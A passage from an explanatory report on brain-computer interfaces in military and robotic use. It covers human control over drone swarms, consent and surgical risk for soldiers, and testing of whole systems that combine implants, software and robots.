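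A version of Miller's problem could also arise if a soldier planned to wait for a family to cross the road before firing, but the decoder treated the plan as a command to fire immediately. Requiring the soldier to pull a physical trigger would guard against both mistakes. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, calls for human control at all times. For an able-bodied soldier, a trigger seems a better way to maintain that control than a faster decoder.

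If a commander orders a swarm of drones to attack the military vehicles at a crossroads, software may have to decide which vehicles are military and whether one is an ambulance. A commander who can't check these decisions doesn't have meaningful control over the attack, even if the brain-computer interface transmitted the order perfectly.

### Surgical risk and consent

Surgery is easier to justify for patients than for healthy operators, even at the same risk, because patients have more to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that implant surgery seriously harmed 20 of every 1,000 people who had it. If those people were paralysed, many of the others might gain a way to communicate or feed themselves, whereas healthy drone operators would only be able to send commands slightly faster than with a joystick.

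Someone with ALS may not have time to wait for safer implants, but healthy people can wait, and they have alternatives to implants. Tyler and colleagues describe 2013 US Air Force research in which passing a weak current through the scalp for 30 minutes improved people's performance on visual search tasks by 25%. This early result doesn't show that the method would help in combat, but testing it further wouldn't require surgery.

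Service members may find it hard to refuse an implant, even if nobody orders them to accept it. They might worry that they would lose a promotion or their place in a unit if they refused. To reduce this pressure, someone outside the chain of command could ask for consent and keep refusals confidential. Service members should also be able to keep the same job without the implant. If only people with implants could fly the drones, refusing would mean giving up the job.

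*Wounds and vulnerabilities* considers special operations personnel as research participants and identifies six medical uses of BCIs that could help those with injuries. An injured soldier has a medical reason to accept the risk, but may still feel pressure to take part. They should know whether the research is meant to treat their injury or to develop equipment for healthy soldiers.

Consent also has to cover what happens after a soldier leaves the military. An implant designed to last 12 to 15 years could easily outlast a military career. Before surgery, the armed forces should agree to pay for its maintenance and removal, and to let the soldier keep it if they depend on it. Otherwise, a soldier who wanted to leave might have to choose between staying in the service and losing support for a device in their brain.

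### Testing the whole system

The implant, the software and the robots can each pass their own tests and still be dangerous when used together. A trial that measures harms from an implant, as Neuralink's speech trial does, can't show whether a robot taking commands from that implant would be safe.

Interfaces that don't require surgery can also raise several kinds of regulatory question. DARPA expected regulators to guide its N3 teams in applying to test investigational devices and investigational new drugs in people. The drug applications were presumably for teams that planned to put particles in the brain or alter neurons. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, asks whether and how BCIs that augment human abilities should be regulated.

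In the tea example, the decoder might have correctly reported that the signal was ambiguous. The software's 86% estimate might also have been accurate, meaning that the user wanted tea in 86% of such cases. The robot might have stayed within its speed limit. Testing each part separately could therefore miss the danger, which came from letting a robot act on an 86% estimate with a person in its way.

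A test of the whole system would include ambiguous signals, a tired user and people walking past the robots. With several robots, it would also have to include a command that reaches all of them when only one has a clear path. Testers would need to repeat at least some of these tests after an update to any part because a new decoder, for example, might give higher confidence scores and make the robots act more often.

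The company that connects the parts seems best placed to run these tests, since it decides how strong a signal the robots need before they act. But if a user connects an implant to a robot through a separate app, the makers of the implant, the app and the robot could each blame the others for an accident. A robot manufacturer could make its robots accept commands only from links it has tested, but it could also use this rule to shut out competitors' implants.
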